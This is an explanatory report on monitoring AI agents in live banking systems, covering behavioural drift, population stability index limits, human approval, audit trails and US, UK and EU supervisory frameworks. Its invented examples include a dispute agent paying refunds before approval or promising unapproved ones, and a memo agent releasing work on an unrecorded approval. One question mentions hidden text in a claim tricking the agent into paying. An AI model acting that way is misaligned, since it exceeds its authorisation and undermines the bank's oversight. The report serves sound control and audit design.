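# Monitoring AI agents in live banking systems: behavioural drift, escalation and audit trails

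## What a banking agent is and how banks have controlled models until now

An AI agent in banking is a software system, built on a language model, that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out through the bank's other systems. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software treats some of that text as commands, for example to look up an account, post a credit or send a letter.

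Banks have used statistical models for decades, for example to score loan applications or flag suspicious payments. They have a settled process for controlling these models, but it was developed for models that turn a fixed set of inputs into a number. An agent may also move money, and its behaviour can change after the bank has approved it. A bank that runs an agent therefore needs a way to notice such changes, a way to stop the agent and bring in people, and records that let an outsider establish what happened.

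### The parts of an agent

*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control framework that model-risk heads at several large banks reviewed in draft. It divides an agent into five parts and the software that joins them. The language model reads the situation and proposes the next step. The instructions, written by the bank, tell the model its task and which policies apply. Tools connect the model to databases, payment systems and mail. Memory holds the documents the model can search and the state of the work so far. Checks, usually called guardrails, test what goes into the model and what comes out. The joining software, which engineers call the orchestration, passes material between the parts and determines which steps the agent can take at each point.

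A bank approves an agent as a combination of model, instructions and tools. A new model version, a reworded instruction or a tool with wider permissions makes it a different agent, even if the name on the approval form stays the same.

How reliably a rule holds depends on which of these parts enforces it. Suppose the bank wants a person to approve any refund above $500 before it goes out. It can write that into the model's instructions, but the rule then holds only as long as the model complies. If the payment system rejects any credit above $500 that arrives without an approval reference, the rule holds whatever text the model produces. Szpruch and colleagues regard rules written into instructions as advisory only, and they think the industry relies on them far too heavily.

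### An invented dispute agent

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to handle card disputes. The figures here are also invented. A customer reports a problem with a card payment, such as goods that never arrived or a shop she does not recognise. The agent reads the claim and the transaction, and may open evidence from the merchant. It applies the bank's refund policy, asks a person to approve any refund above $500, posts the credit and writes to the customer. It handles 2,000 cases a day and makes about eight tool calls (single requests to another system) per case, or about 16,000 calls a day.

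A claim for $640 might go like this:

| Call | What the agent does | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads the customer's claim | None outside the agent |
| 2 | Reads the card transaction | None outside the agent |
| 3 | Reads the customer's account | None outside the agent |
| 4 | Opens the merchant's evidence (optional) | None outside the agent |
| 5 | Looks up the refund policy | None outside the agent |
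| 6 | Requests a person's approval | The case waits for an answer |
| 7 | Posts the credit | Money moves |
| 8 | Writes to the customer | A letter leaves the bank |

The agent skips the sixth call, and perhaps the fourth, for a $90 claim. It may make a dozen calls for a muddled claim, because it goes back to look something up.

Suppose the agent swaps calls 6 and 7, posting the $640 before it requests approval, and the person then approves. The bank ends the day with the same credit, approval and letter as in the original sequence. Anyone who inspects only those results will find nothing wrong, even though the agent paid out the bank's money before anyone had authorised it.

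This is why the thing to control is the run, meaning the full sequence of steps on one case. Szpruch and colleagues call it a trajectory and write it as a chain of states and actions. For a run of eight steps the chain is

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s₇, a₇, s₈)

where each *a* is an action and each *s* is the situation before or after it, reduced to what matters for control: the agent's role, how sensitive the data is, whether an approval exists. In the table the approval request is a₅ and the credit a₆. "Approval before any credit above $500" is a statement about the order of items in τ, so a test that looks only at the final balance and the letter cannot check it. Many of the failures that worry Szpruch and colleagues have this form: a skipped approval, a tool used unsafely, private data opened on the way to a perfectly good answer.

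The bank also cannot test every run in advance. If the agent could pick any of its eight tools at each of eight steps, there would be 8⁸ possible sequences, or nearly 17 million. Most would be senseless, and the orchestration would rule many out. But the count doesn't include variations in the customer's wording, and small differences in phrasing can change the steps an agent takes. Testing before launch therefore covers only a sample of runs, and others first occur in production.

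### Model risk management

Model risk management is a bank's process for listing, validating, approving and monitoring the models it relies on. For many years, the main guidance for US banks was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter issued in 2011. US regulators revised it in April 2026. The British counterpart is Supervisory Statement 1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

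For a credit-scoring model, for example, the bank first records the model in an inventory, with its owner, purpose and known limits, and grades it by how much depends on it. People who did not build the model then validate it by examining the data and logic and measuring how well it predicts outcomes for applicants who were not in its training data. Once the model is in use, analysts check every month or quarter whether applicants and scores still resemble those from validation, commonly with the population stability index, which measures how far a distribution has shifted. Later, they compare predictions with outcomes. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 3% chance of default and 5% of them defaulted, the bank has to recalibrate it.

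Banks divide responsibility for a model among three lines of defence. The business unit that uses the model owns it and answers for its results. The risk function sets the standards, carries out or reviews the validation, and can refuse approval. Internal audit checks that the other two did their work. At the invented bank, these would be card operations, the model risk team and the auditors.

Szpruch and colleagues keep the lines of defence but reallocate some of the work. The first line is responsible for the particular use and its outcomes. The second is responsible for a catalogue of approved "capabilities", each a bounded set of actions with its own permissions, constraints and required evidence. One capability could be posting a credit up to a stated limit. Security and operations staff manage the tool permissions and protect the integrity of the logs. A credit score requires little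 of this work because it has no permissions of its own. The dispute agent's permission to post credits is probably the most important fact in its inventory entry.

Quarterly reviews can also find problems late or miss them. If the dispute agent works every day and its behaviour changes the morning after a review, it will have handled around 180,000 cases by the next one. A quarterly average may also look acceptable even when a small number of runs go badly wrong.

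In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records several participants saying that traditional validation, with its emphasis on understanding how a model's inputs map to its outputs, would not be sustainable in its current form as agents spread. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits around the outcomes of the whole system. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific guidance, and several called the existing British statement pragmatic. The summary is weak evidence about what banks do, because it names nobody and regulated firms have an interest in lighter validation. But the participants' view of validation fits the diagnosis of Szpruch and colleagues, who argue for more control during operation.

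### Data drift, concept drift and behavioural drift

"Drift" covers several different changes, and a bank that confuses them will look for the cause in the wrong place.

Data drift is a change in the inputs. For example, if a ticket seller goes bankrupt, claims about cancelled concerts might fill much of a dispute agent's queue for some weeks. The agent and the right answer to any given claim remain the same, but the validators may hardly have tested this mix of claims.

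Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. For example, dishonest customers may learn which wording gets a refund for goods they actually received, and share it. A claim with the same wording and evidence as one from last year then deserves more suspicion. An agent that keeps treating such claims the same way will make more mistakes, even though it has not changed.

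Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts. At approval, the dispute agent opened the merchant's evidence in most contested cases. Some months later, with similar claims and the same policy, it opens the evidence much less often and goes straight to issuing the credit. The policy makes opening the evidence optional, so no single run breaks a rule, and the change is visible only across many runs. Szpruch and colleagues call this kind of change orchestration drift. Their examples include shorter paths, heavier reliance on one source and fewer abstentions, and they want banks to monitor it separately from drift in the data or the underlying model. Behavioural drift is a slightly broader term because it also includes changes within a step, such as when the agent begins to write letters promising customers things the bank has not decided.

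The three can be hard to tell apart in production. The bankrupt ticket seller sends in no evidence, so the agent opens evidence less often overall, which looks like behavioural drift on a chart. An analyst who compares concert claims with earlier concert claims, and grocery claims with earlier grocery claims, would see that the agent treats each kind as it did before.

### What banks run in production

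The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, have surveyed British firms about AI since 2019. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, and is now mainly of historical interest. It found that 75% of respondents used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most agents are built on, made up 17% of reported uses.

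A fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. It covers 196 firms, of which 86% use AI. Only the 105 firms that completed the full version were asked about agents. Of those, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

The same share of firms, 80%, had agents that support decisions. At 46% of firms, agents carried out actions within predefined rules, and at 22% they needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. The most common types were office-productivity and coding agents. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer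 outcomes. The invented dispute agent pays customers and settles their claims, which goes well beyond what most of these firms run or plan to run soon.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the survey's respondents and questions both changed after 2024, so the rise from 75% to 86% should be read with caution. It also notes that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Those firms include insurers and investment companies as well as banks. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the top ten respondents account for 43% of all reported AI systems.

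Other surveys give very different numbers. Hong Kong's securities regulator questioned 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and counted live use separately from trials. It found that 30% had agents in their operations and 25% were running pilots, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. A Hong Kong Academy of Finance study put current use among financial institutions at only 13%, with 56% planning it, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 41% of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries said they used agentic AI, in research co-produced by SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software. In a March 2026 survey of 150 British banking leaders by SaaScada, a supplier of core banking software, 31% were deploying AI of any type in core operations or decisions, according to The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared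 for agentic AI*. Much of this spread probably comes from what each survey counted. For example, a bank whose programmers use a coding agent can truthfully say that it uses agentic AI but has no AI in core operations or decisions.

Announcements do not reliably show whether banks are using agents in live systems. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the trade body techUK, describes agentic fraud detection in working contact centres and says that its cases are production systems. The agentic payment projects that have applied to the FCA's testing schemes, however, are pilots. In trading, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide what to buy or sell, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged on 1 April 2026 that firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that threaten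 the financial system, but warned that the risk could grow quickly, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

Monitoring lags behind deployment. In the British survey, 94% of full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms rate as highly material. For systems they had built themselves, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, but only 24% could do so for systems they had bought. In the SAS and Microsoft research, 19% of banks had real-time drift monitoring, and 42% had no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses its limits. Vendors of monitoring software benefit from findings like these, but the regulators' own figures also show that monitoring is behind.

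## What conventional model monitoring measures and what it misses in an agent

A credit-scoring model takes facts about an applicant, such as income and past arrears, and returns a score. The bank approves most applicants above a cut-off and declines most of those below it. Staff monitor the model by checking whether a given score still indicates the same risk as when the bank approved the model. An agent needs some of the same checks, but those checks miss most of what it does.

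### How banks monitor a credit score

Analysts compare recent applicants with those whose records were used to build the model. If the model learned mainly from salaried workers and the bank has since advertised to students, its scores may be unreliable for many of the new applicants. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) notes that analysts typically make this comparison before they know how the recent loans have performed. The comparison can therefore give an early warning, but it cannot show that the model's predictions have become worse.

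Once some borrowers have defaulted, analysts can test ranking power, which is whether the defaulters had worse scores than the borrowers who paid. They commonly pair every defaulter with every payer and calculate the share of pairs in which the defaulter had the worse score. Random scores would give about 50%.

Calibration measures whether the predicted level of risk is right. A model that predicts 3% defaults when 5% occur may still rank borrowers as well as before, but the lender has charged too little for the risk. Because a model can pass one of these tests and fail another, banks report them separately. The *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024) from Fair4All Finance, a British body that promotes affordable credit, has one worked example each for discrimination (ranking power), accuracy and stability.

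Lending staff sometimes overrule the model's score, and the bank tracks how those loans turn out. If loans that staff approved against the score perform well, the staff probably have information the model doesn't use. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners with text from 2007, lists override performance among the reports managers should review. It also tells examiners to check whether managers periodically revalidate each model and compare its actual performance with what they expected.

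This kind of monitoring is slow. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. A lender must therefore wait up to two years to find out fully how well today's scores rank its applicants. Analysts can look at early arrears in the meantime. The wait is tolerable because the scoring formula normally stays the same until the bank decides to change it.

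### The population stability index

To calculate the population stability index (PSI), analysts sort cases into bands and compare each band's share now with its share at the baseline:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here *qᵢ* is the baseline share of band *i*, *pᵢ* is its current share, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ is the sum over all bands. Both factors are positive when a band's share grows and negative when it shrinks, so every change adds to the total.

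*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index and its customary thresholds to Lewis, who coined the name in 1994. Under these thresholds, a bank takes no action if the value is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25.

With the invented dispute agent, for example, customers might begin to dispute larger amounts, or the agent might more often decide a dispute without opening the merchant's evidence.

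| | Baseline | Now | Adds to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small claims | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium claims | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Large claims | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| PSI for claim amounts | | | 0.041 |
| Decided without the evidence | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0110 |
| Decided with the evidence | 99.5% | 98.5% | 0.0001 |
| PSI for use of evidence | | | 0.011 |

Both values are far below 0.10, so a conventional report would mark both as stable. The change in claim amounts scores almost four times as high, although it may only mean that prices have risen. The other change means that the agent now decides 30 cases a day without looking at the merchant's side, up from 10, which adds 1,800 such cases over a 90-day quarter. These may be harmless, for example if those merchants sent nothing useful. But if dishonest customers have found a wording that gets a refund without any check, the bank is losing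 money through a change that its report marks as stable.

The index is so low because its formula multiplies the change in share by the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old shares. The share of cases without evidence has tripled, but it has risen by only one percentage point. The index would reach 0.10 only if that share rose to about 4.8%, or 97 cases a day, and 0.25 only if it rose to about 8.9%, or 178 a day. These thresholds suit a lender checking whether its applicants have changed broadly, but not the monitoring of a rare action that can do a lot of harm.

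The thresholds also ignore the number of cases in the sample. Yurdakul objected in a doctoral thesis, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018), that banks use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten equal bands, only 50 cases and no real change, the index was 0.25 or more in 24% of samples, which would lead the bank to rebuild a sound model. With 500 cases and a real shift of 0.10, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of samples. The second result is a weaker criticism than they suggest, since the customary rule calls for investigation at 0.10, not a new model. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) reports a variable whose average PSI was above 0.25 but whose PSI was below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated data sets.

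A single day's cases are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the dispute agent's PSI of 0.011, provided that the cases are reasonably independent of each other. When nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of cases averages roughly the number of bands minus one, so with 2,000 cases and two bands, chance would produce a PSI of around 0.0005. The observed value is about 22 times that. The shift in claim amounts is also far larger than chance would produce. A statistical test can show that both changes are real, but somebody who understands card disputes has to decide which of them matters.

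Potgieter and colleagues propose that banks decide this in advance. The bank states the largest change it will tolerate in any band, then tests whether the actual change exceeds it. Under their method, the tolerance can't be larger than the smallest baseline share. For the use of evidence that share is 0.5%, so the bank could accept a rise to 1.0% at most, or 20 cases a day. This suits an agent better than a fixed 0.10, but the bank still has to know which behaviour to count.

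*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that the population stability index becomes infinite when a category appears in one population but not the other. Suppose the dispute agent never changed a customer's postal address during testing and now does so twice a day. The baseline share is zero, and the formula divides by it. Analysts can get round this by merging categories or replacing the zero with a small number, but merging hides the new behaviour, and the choice of small number largely determines the result. An alert for any action with a baseline of zero would serve the bank better.

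### How an agent differs from a score

Some conventional checks carry over to the dispute agent. The bank should still watch the mix of claims, for the same reason a lender watches its applicants. Ranking power and calibration have no direct equivalent, because the agent produces refunds and letters, not a probability that the bank could compare with outcomes. Overrides exist only where a person sees the case, which at the invented bank means refunds above $500. Even then, reviewers rarely see the whole run, according to Szpruch and colleagues. They usually get a summary or the final output, so they may approve a refund without knowing that the agent never opened the evidence.

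| | Credit score | Invented dispute agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of analysis | One applicant and one score | A whole run, including the order of its steps |
| What counts as a change | Applicants, scores or default rates move from the baseline | Claims or outcomes move, or the agent takes different steps with similar claims |
| Speed of feedback | Up to 24 months for defaults | Seconds for a tool call; weeks, or never, for whether a refund was right |
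| Who can change the system | The bank's model team or the score's supplier | Also the language model's supplier, the owners of each tool and the writers of the refund policy |
| Reproducibility | The same version and inputs give the same score | The same claim can lead to a different run |
| What a failure looks like | Too many defaults at a given score | A wrong refund, or a right refund reached by a forbidden route |

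Feedback on the agent's decisions arrives faster than a lender's feedback on its loans, but it is less informative. The bank can see within seconds that the agent has posted a credit, but this doesn't show whether the customer deserved it. A customer who wrongly loses a dispute will often complain, while one who wrongly wins has good reason to keep quiet. A low complaint rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent decides well, and the rate may even fall as the agent becomes too generous.

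A credit score also depends on outsiders, so the two systems differ only in degree in who can change them. The FDIC chapter describes lenders that do not report a customer's credit limit. The scoring model may then use the highest balance on record instead, which makes the customer appear to be using more of the available credit and can lower the score. But the formula stays the same, and analysts can trace the effect to one input. With the agent, a new language model or a rewritten paragraph of the refund policy can change decisions on claims that look exactly like last month's.

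An agent's decisions are also harder to reproduce. A validator who doubts a credit score can enter the same inputs into the same version of the model and get the same number. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent given the same claim twice may open the evidence once and skip it once. The data in the other systems will also have changed. For example, once the agent has posted the $640 credit from the earlier example, the account differs from the one it read. To find out why the agent acted as it did, the validator needs a record of the original run, including what each tool returned.

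The largest gap concerns failures of process. Szpruch and colleagues illustrate them with an agent that drafts a credit memo for a bank's committee on an invented company's loan application. In one case, the agent uses accounts that are 26 months old, although the bank's policy requires accounts no older than 18 months. In another, it reads "approval confirmed verbally" in a conversation and releases the memo, although nobody has recorded an approval.

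Suppose that newer accounts would have led to the same recommendation, that the committee would have approved the memo, and that the company repays the loan. An analyst who compares recommendations with defaults, as a lender does with a scoring model, will count this loan as a success for the agent. But the bank was lucky. The next company's finances may have collapsed in the past 26 months, and the next committee may have good reasons to refuse. The analyst will discover the fault only after one of those loans defaults, even though the fault was already present in the first run.

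In other cases the breach is itself the harm, as when the dispute agent issues the correct refund but reads an unrelated customer's account in the process.

### Whether the old framework can be stretched

Participants in this debate disagree over whether a bank can extend model risk management to cover agents or needs something different, but none of them defends quarterly PSI reports as sufficient for agents.

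*Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, published in February 2026 by IBM's risk and compliance consultancy, IBM Promontory, argues that banks can govern agents by extending their existing risk management and do not need a new, AI-specific system. Besides model risk management and the three lines of defence, banks already have an operational risk function, which deals with losses from failed processes, people and systems. IBM Promontory would use model risk management to define acceptable behaviour and measure departures from it, and operational risk management to prevent, contain and repair failures.

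There are practical reasons to leave this with existing functions. Card operations already has a procedure for recording the loss, finding the cause and correcting the account if the dispute agent wrongly refunds $640. A separate AI department with its own procedure would create arguments about who is responsible for the problem. The existing functions also have the authority to refuse approval, which a new committee might take years to acquire.

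But the same paper concedes that most frameworks assume a model stays static between reviews, and that agents invalidate this assumption by design. It calls for revalidation when behaviour drifts, as well as on a schedule.

Calculating the old measures more often would not be enough. If the invented bank calculated its PSI for the use of evidence every day instead of every quarter, the index would be 0.011 on both the first and the ninetieth day after the change, and the bank would classify the result as "stable" every time. A daily index of claim amounts would not detect a credit issued before its approval. The bank has to measure different things, and IBM Promontory proposes monitoring tool use and departures from the expected workflow, along with automatic means of halting the agent. The old framework remains useful mostly for assigning roles: who owns the agent, who challenges the owner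 and who audits both. The claim that no new paradigm is needed is convincing about those roles but much less so about monitoring.

A second IBM Promontory paper, *Beyond the Black Box*, came out in May 2026 with different named authors and a very different tone. *Beyond the Black Box* argues that banks now have to "fundamentally reconceptualize" how they identify, assess, monitor and control model risk. It considers an inventory with one static model per entry obsolete, and recommends that validators examine an agent's permissions as well as how well it predicts. Yet like the first paper, it keeps the three lines of defence and the grading by materiality and complexity, adding criteria for autonomy and access. The two papers recommend much the same work, which suggests that the disagreement over a "new paradigm" is partly about terminology.

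Szpruch and colleagues, writing in April 2026, describe periodic review as "increasingly strained" and want control to operate while the agent is running. Software would check each proposed step against the bank's rules and block any that broke them. Their argument is strongest for immediate harm. If the agent tries to post $640 without an approval, a block prevents the payment, while even a good daily report would only record it. They, too, build on model risk management. Their catalogue of approved capabilities extends the model inventory, and they say their framework does not fundamentally alter who is responsible for what.

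Blocking unauthorised steps does not prevent all orchestration drift, although Szpruch and colleagues conclude that it does in their credit-memo illustration. By their own earlier definition, this kind of drift can happen when no single run breaks a rule. The dispute agent is allowed to skip the merchant's evidence, so a block would not stop it from doing so in all 30 of the day's cases. To detect this, somebody has to compare many runs with a baseline, as analysts of credit scores have always done with different data. Szpruch and colleagues ask for that comparison elsewhere in the paper, and a bank that installed only the blocks would miss the drift.

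Neither side has shown that its approach works better in operation. IBM Promontory's February paper describes one use case from insurance and one from banking without measured results, and Szpruch and colleagues rely on worked illustrations. The two sides also have different commercial interests. IBM Promontory's named authors include consultants who advise financial firms on risk, and both of its positions can bring in clients, because a firm told that its framework needs renewing or rethinking has a reason to hire help. Szpruch and Sudjianto give university affiliations, Bhatti appears as independent and Ang is with a firm called Quaintitative. These affiliations don't show whether any of them sells related services. Most reviewers of their draft run or work in model risk and AI governance at banks, departments that would gain work under the proposal, and two are from the consultancy Oliver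 Wyman.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, defines a model in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The bulletin leaves agentic AI out of scope because the technology is new and changing quickly, not because regulators found that model risk management cannot handle it. Regulators have not settled how to treat agentic AI and plan to ask banks for information about it.

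The disagreement over human review has the clearest practical consequences. In February, IBM Promontory called human review mandatory for agents in the two highest risk tiers, with a person accountable for the final validation of outputs. Szpruch and colleagues think that people cannot check every decision, because agents work too fast and long runs overload the reviewer. For the invented dispute agent, reviewing every case for five minutes would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight hours each. A bank could hire enough reviewers at this volume, but they would use up much of the labour that the agent was meant to save, and five minutes is not long to retrace eight tool calls.

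By May, IBM Promontory had also concluded that manually reviewing every action is impractical. It recommends sending uncertain cases to people and spot-checking routine ones at random. The invented bank requires approval only for refunds above $500, so it relies on whatever monitoring it has built to check the rest.

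## Which rules and supervisory expectations apply

US bank regulators have issued no binding rules specifically for AI agents. A US bank running the hypothetical dispute agent would still have to obey the laws that protect card customers, and its regulator could ask how the bank tracks and stops the agent. British regulators rely mainly on general rules and guidance. In the EU, the AI Act sets detailed requirements for some of banks' uses of AI, chiefly credit scoring.

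These texts differ in legal force. A law or regulation binds the bank, and a regulator can penalise a breach. Guidance describes practices the regulator considers sound, and a bank may depart from them with good reason. Examiners, who inspect banks for a regulator, can also ask about matters that no text covers. The bank has to answer, and it can infer the regulator's concerns from the questions.

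| Text | Issuer and date | Force | Would it cover the dispute agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation Z (consumer credit) | US federal rule, long in force | Binding | Yes, for credit cards |
| Model risk guidance, SR 26-2 | Three US agencies, 17 April 2026 | Guidance | No |
| AI Supervisory Framework | US state supervisors, September 2026 | Aid to examiners | Probably, at a state-chartered bank |
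| Bulletin 2026-54 | OCC, 4 November 2026 | Aid to examiners | Yes, at a national bank |
| Supervisory Statement 1/23 | Prudential Regulation Authority, in effect since May 2024 | Supervisory expectations | Probably, at a large British bank |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | EU, from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Binding | No, unless it assesses creditworthiness |
| Sound practices for AI | Financial Stability Board, 15 October 2026 | Recommendations | Yes, in principle |

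### US law and the April 2026 guidance

Regulation Z gives a credit-card issuer two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve a written billing dispute, whether a clerk or an AI agent handles it. Federal law also forbids unfair, deceptive or abusive practices towards consumers. If the dispute agent began to promise customers refunds that the bank had not decided to pay, its letters could break that law, even if the bank had followed all the guidance on AI.

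On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2 and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. It does not cover generative or agentic AI. The OCC expects it to be most useful to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The dispute agent would probably fall outside the guidance even without that exclusion, because it produces refunds and letters, not the quantitative estimates that define a model. If the agent also consulted a statistical fraud score before deciding a claim, the guidance would cover the score, which is a model but cannot move money, and not the agent, which issues the refunds. The payment system's fixed rule that rejects credits above $500 without an approval reference would also fall outside the guidance, because the agencies exclude simple rule-based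 software too.

The new guidance is also less strict about the models it does cover. A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), notes that the 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new guidance sets no interval. For models a bank considers immaterial, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* allows the bank to do little more than list them, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material.

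Banks still have to manage the risks of agents that the guidance excludes. Sullivan & Cromwell explain that the agencies recommend that banks use their broader risk management and governance practices to choose controls for these tools. The agencies also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Such practices include conduct that exposes a bank to abnormal risk of loss. The agencies can act against them whether or not a system counts as a model, so the exclusion would be unlikely to protect a bank that lost a great deal of money because nobody was monitoring its agent.

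In April the agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, including banks' use of agentic AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a client note from mid-November, lists the April guidance and a state framework as regulatory background, but no such request. This weakly suggests that the request had not appeared by then.

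### The OCC's framework for examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a supervisory framework for AI on 4 November in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC was the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The framework applies to national banks (those with a federal charter), federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks.

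The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) to mean everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It took the term, which usually means a machine far more capable than any person, from an executive order published in October 2026. Under the OCC's definition, the invented dispute agent is "agentic SI", even though it only settles card claims. The OCC also discloses that it used such a system to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed and approved the text.

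The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six "pillars". The questions in the last column are invented.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the dispute agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May the agent change a customer's address? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | Can the bank recover a credit posted in error? |
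| Control | Human approval and live supervision; cybersecurity; privacy; data governance; legal compliance; model risk management | Could hidden text in a claim trick the agent into paying it? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who would notice if the agent stopped opening merchants' evidence? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience | Who handles 2,000 cases a day if the agent is off? |
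| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Can the bank prove that approval came before the credit? |

The OCC also treats human controls as part of oversight and cybersecurity as part of resilience. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches the system at work and can intervene. The invented bank has a person in the loop only for refunds above $500.

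The purpose component is directly relevant to the order of steps in a run. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a bank define an agent's permitted actions in testable terms. Activity outside the approved purpose may then count as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. An examiner could therefore record a failure if the dispute agent posted the $640 credit before getting approval.

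The OCC's model risk component restores some of what the agencies left out in April. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that certain model risk principles "may be instructive" for validating and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt how often and how independently it does this work, depending on the consequences of failure, how fast the system changes, how much its outputs vary and whether it relies on an outside supplier's model. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when updates, prompts or suppliers can change its behaviour. This is close to the position of IBM Promontory and of Szpruch and colleagues, but the OCC does not say how often a bank should revalidate.

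According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC suggests that banks monitor both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". The OCC leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to the bank. The invented agent's decisions without the merchant's evidence tripled while its population stability index still counted as stable. If dishonest customers had caused the increase, it could be the kind of rare event the OCC means, and an examiner could reasonably ask why the bank's report didn't show it.

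National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says that banks should consider keeping records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. A bank would need these records to repair harm as well as to explain it. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC suggests that after an error a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each of them and have someone independent confirm that the repair is complete. If the dispute agent had wrongly refused claims for a month and the bank had kept only the refusal letters, the bank could not tell whose evidence the agent had ignored and would have to reopen every refusal.

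The OCC generally regards a bank as still responsible for work it outsources, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The same note points out that a supplier's software may itself run on a model from another company, with which the bank has no contract. A decision at that company could then change the dispute agent. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists advance notice of material model changes among the contract terms that the OCC encourages banks to consider.

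US regulators may relax their general guidance on suppliers. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the three federal bank agencies and the credit union regulator want to replace 2023 guidance that they believe banks have applied too broadly. They took comments until 16 November 2026. Under the proposal, banks could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical, and they would not face supervisory action solely for failing to follow the final guidance.

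### How much weight the framework carries

The OCC's framework creates no requirements. The OCC mostly writes that a bank "may" or "could" do something, calls the framework a living document, and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Steptoe and Greenberg Traurig both report that the OCC also tells examiners that banks are not expected to assess themselves against the framework.

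Banks will probably assess themselves against the OCC's framework anyway, so that they have answers ready for what examiners may look for. The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners, and Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says they may refer to it in upcoming examinations. Law firms' advice to prepare deserves some caution, since they earn money from helping clients do so.

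State-chartered banks fall outside the OCC's framework. Since September 2026, their state examiners have had the Conference of State Bank Supervisors' AI Supervisory Framework, which Steptoe describes as a risk-based approach to assessing AI at financial institutions. In Steptoe's view, both frameworks generally rely on existing principles and do not impose new AI-specific requirements.

### What examiners are already asking

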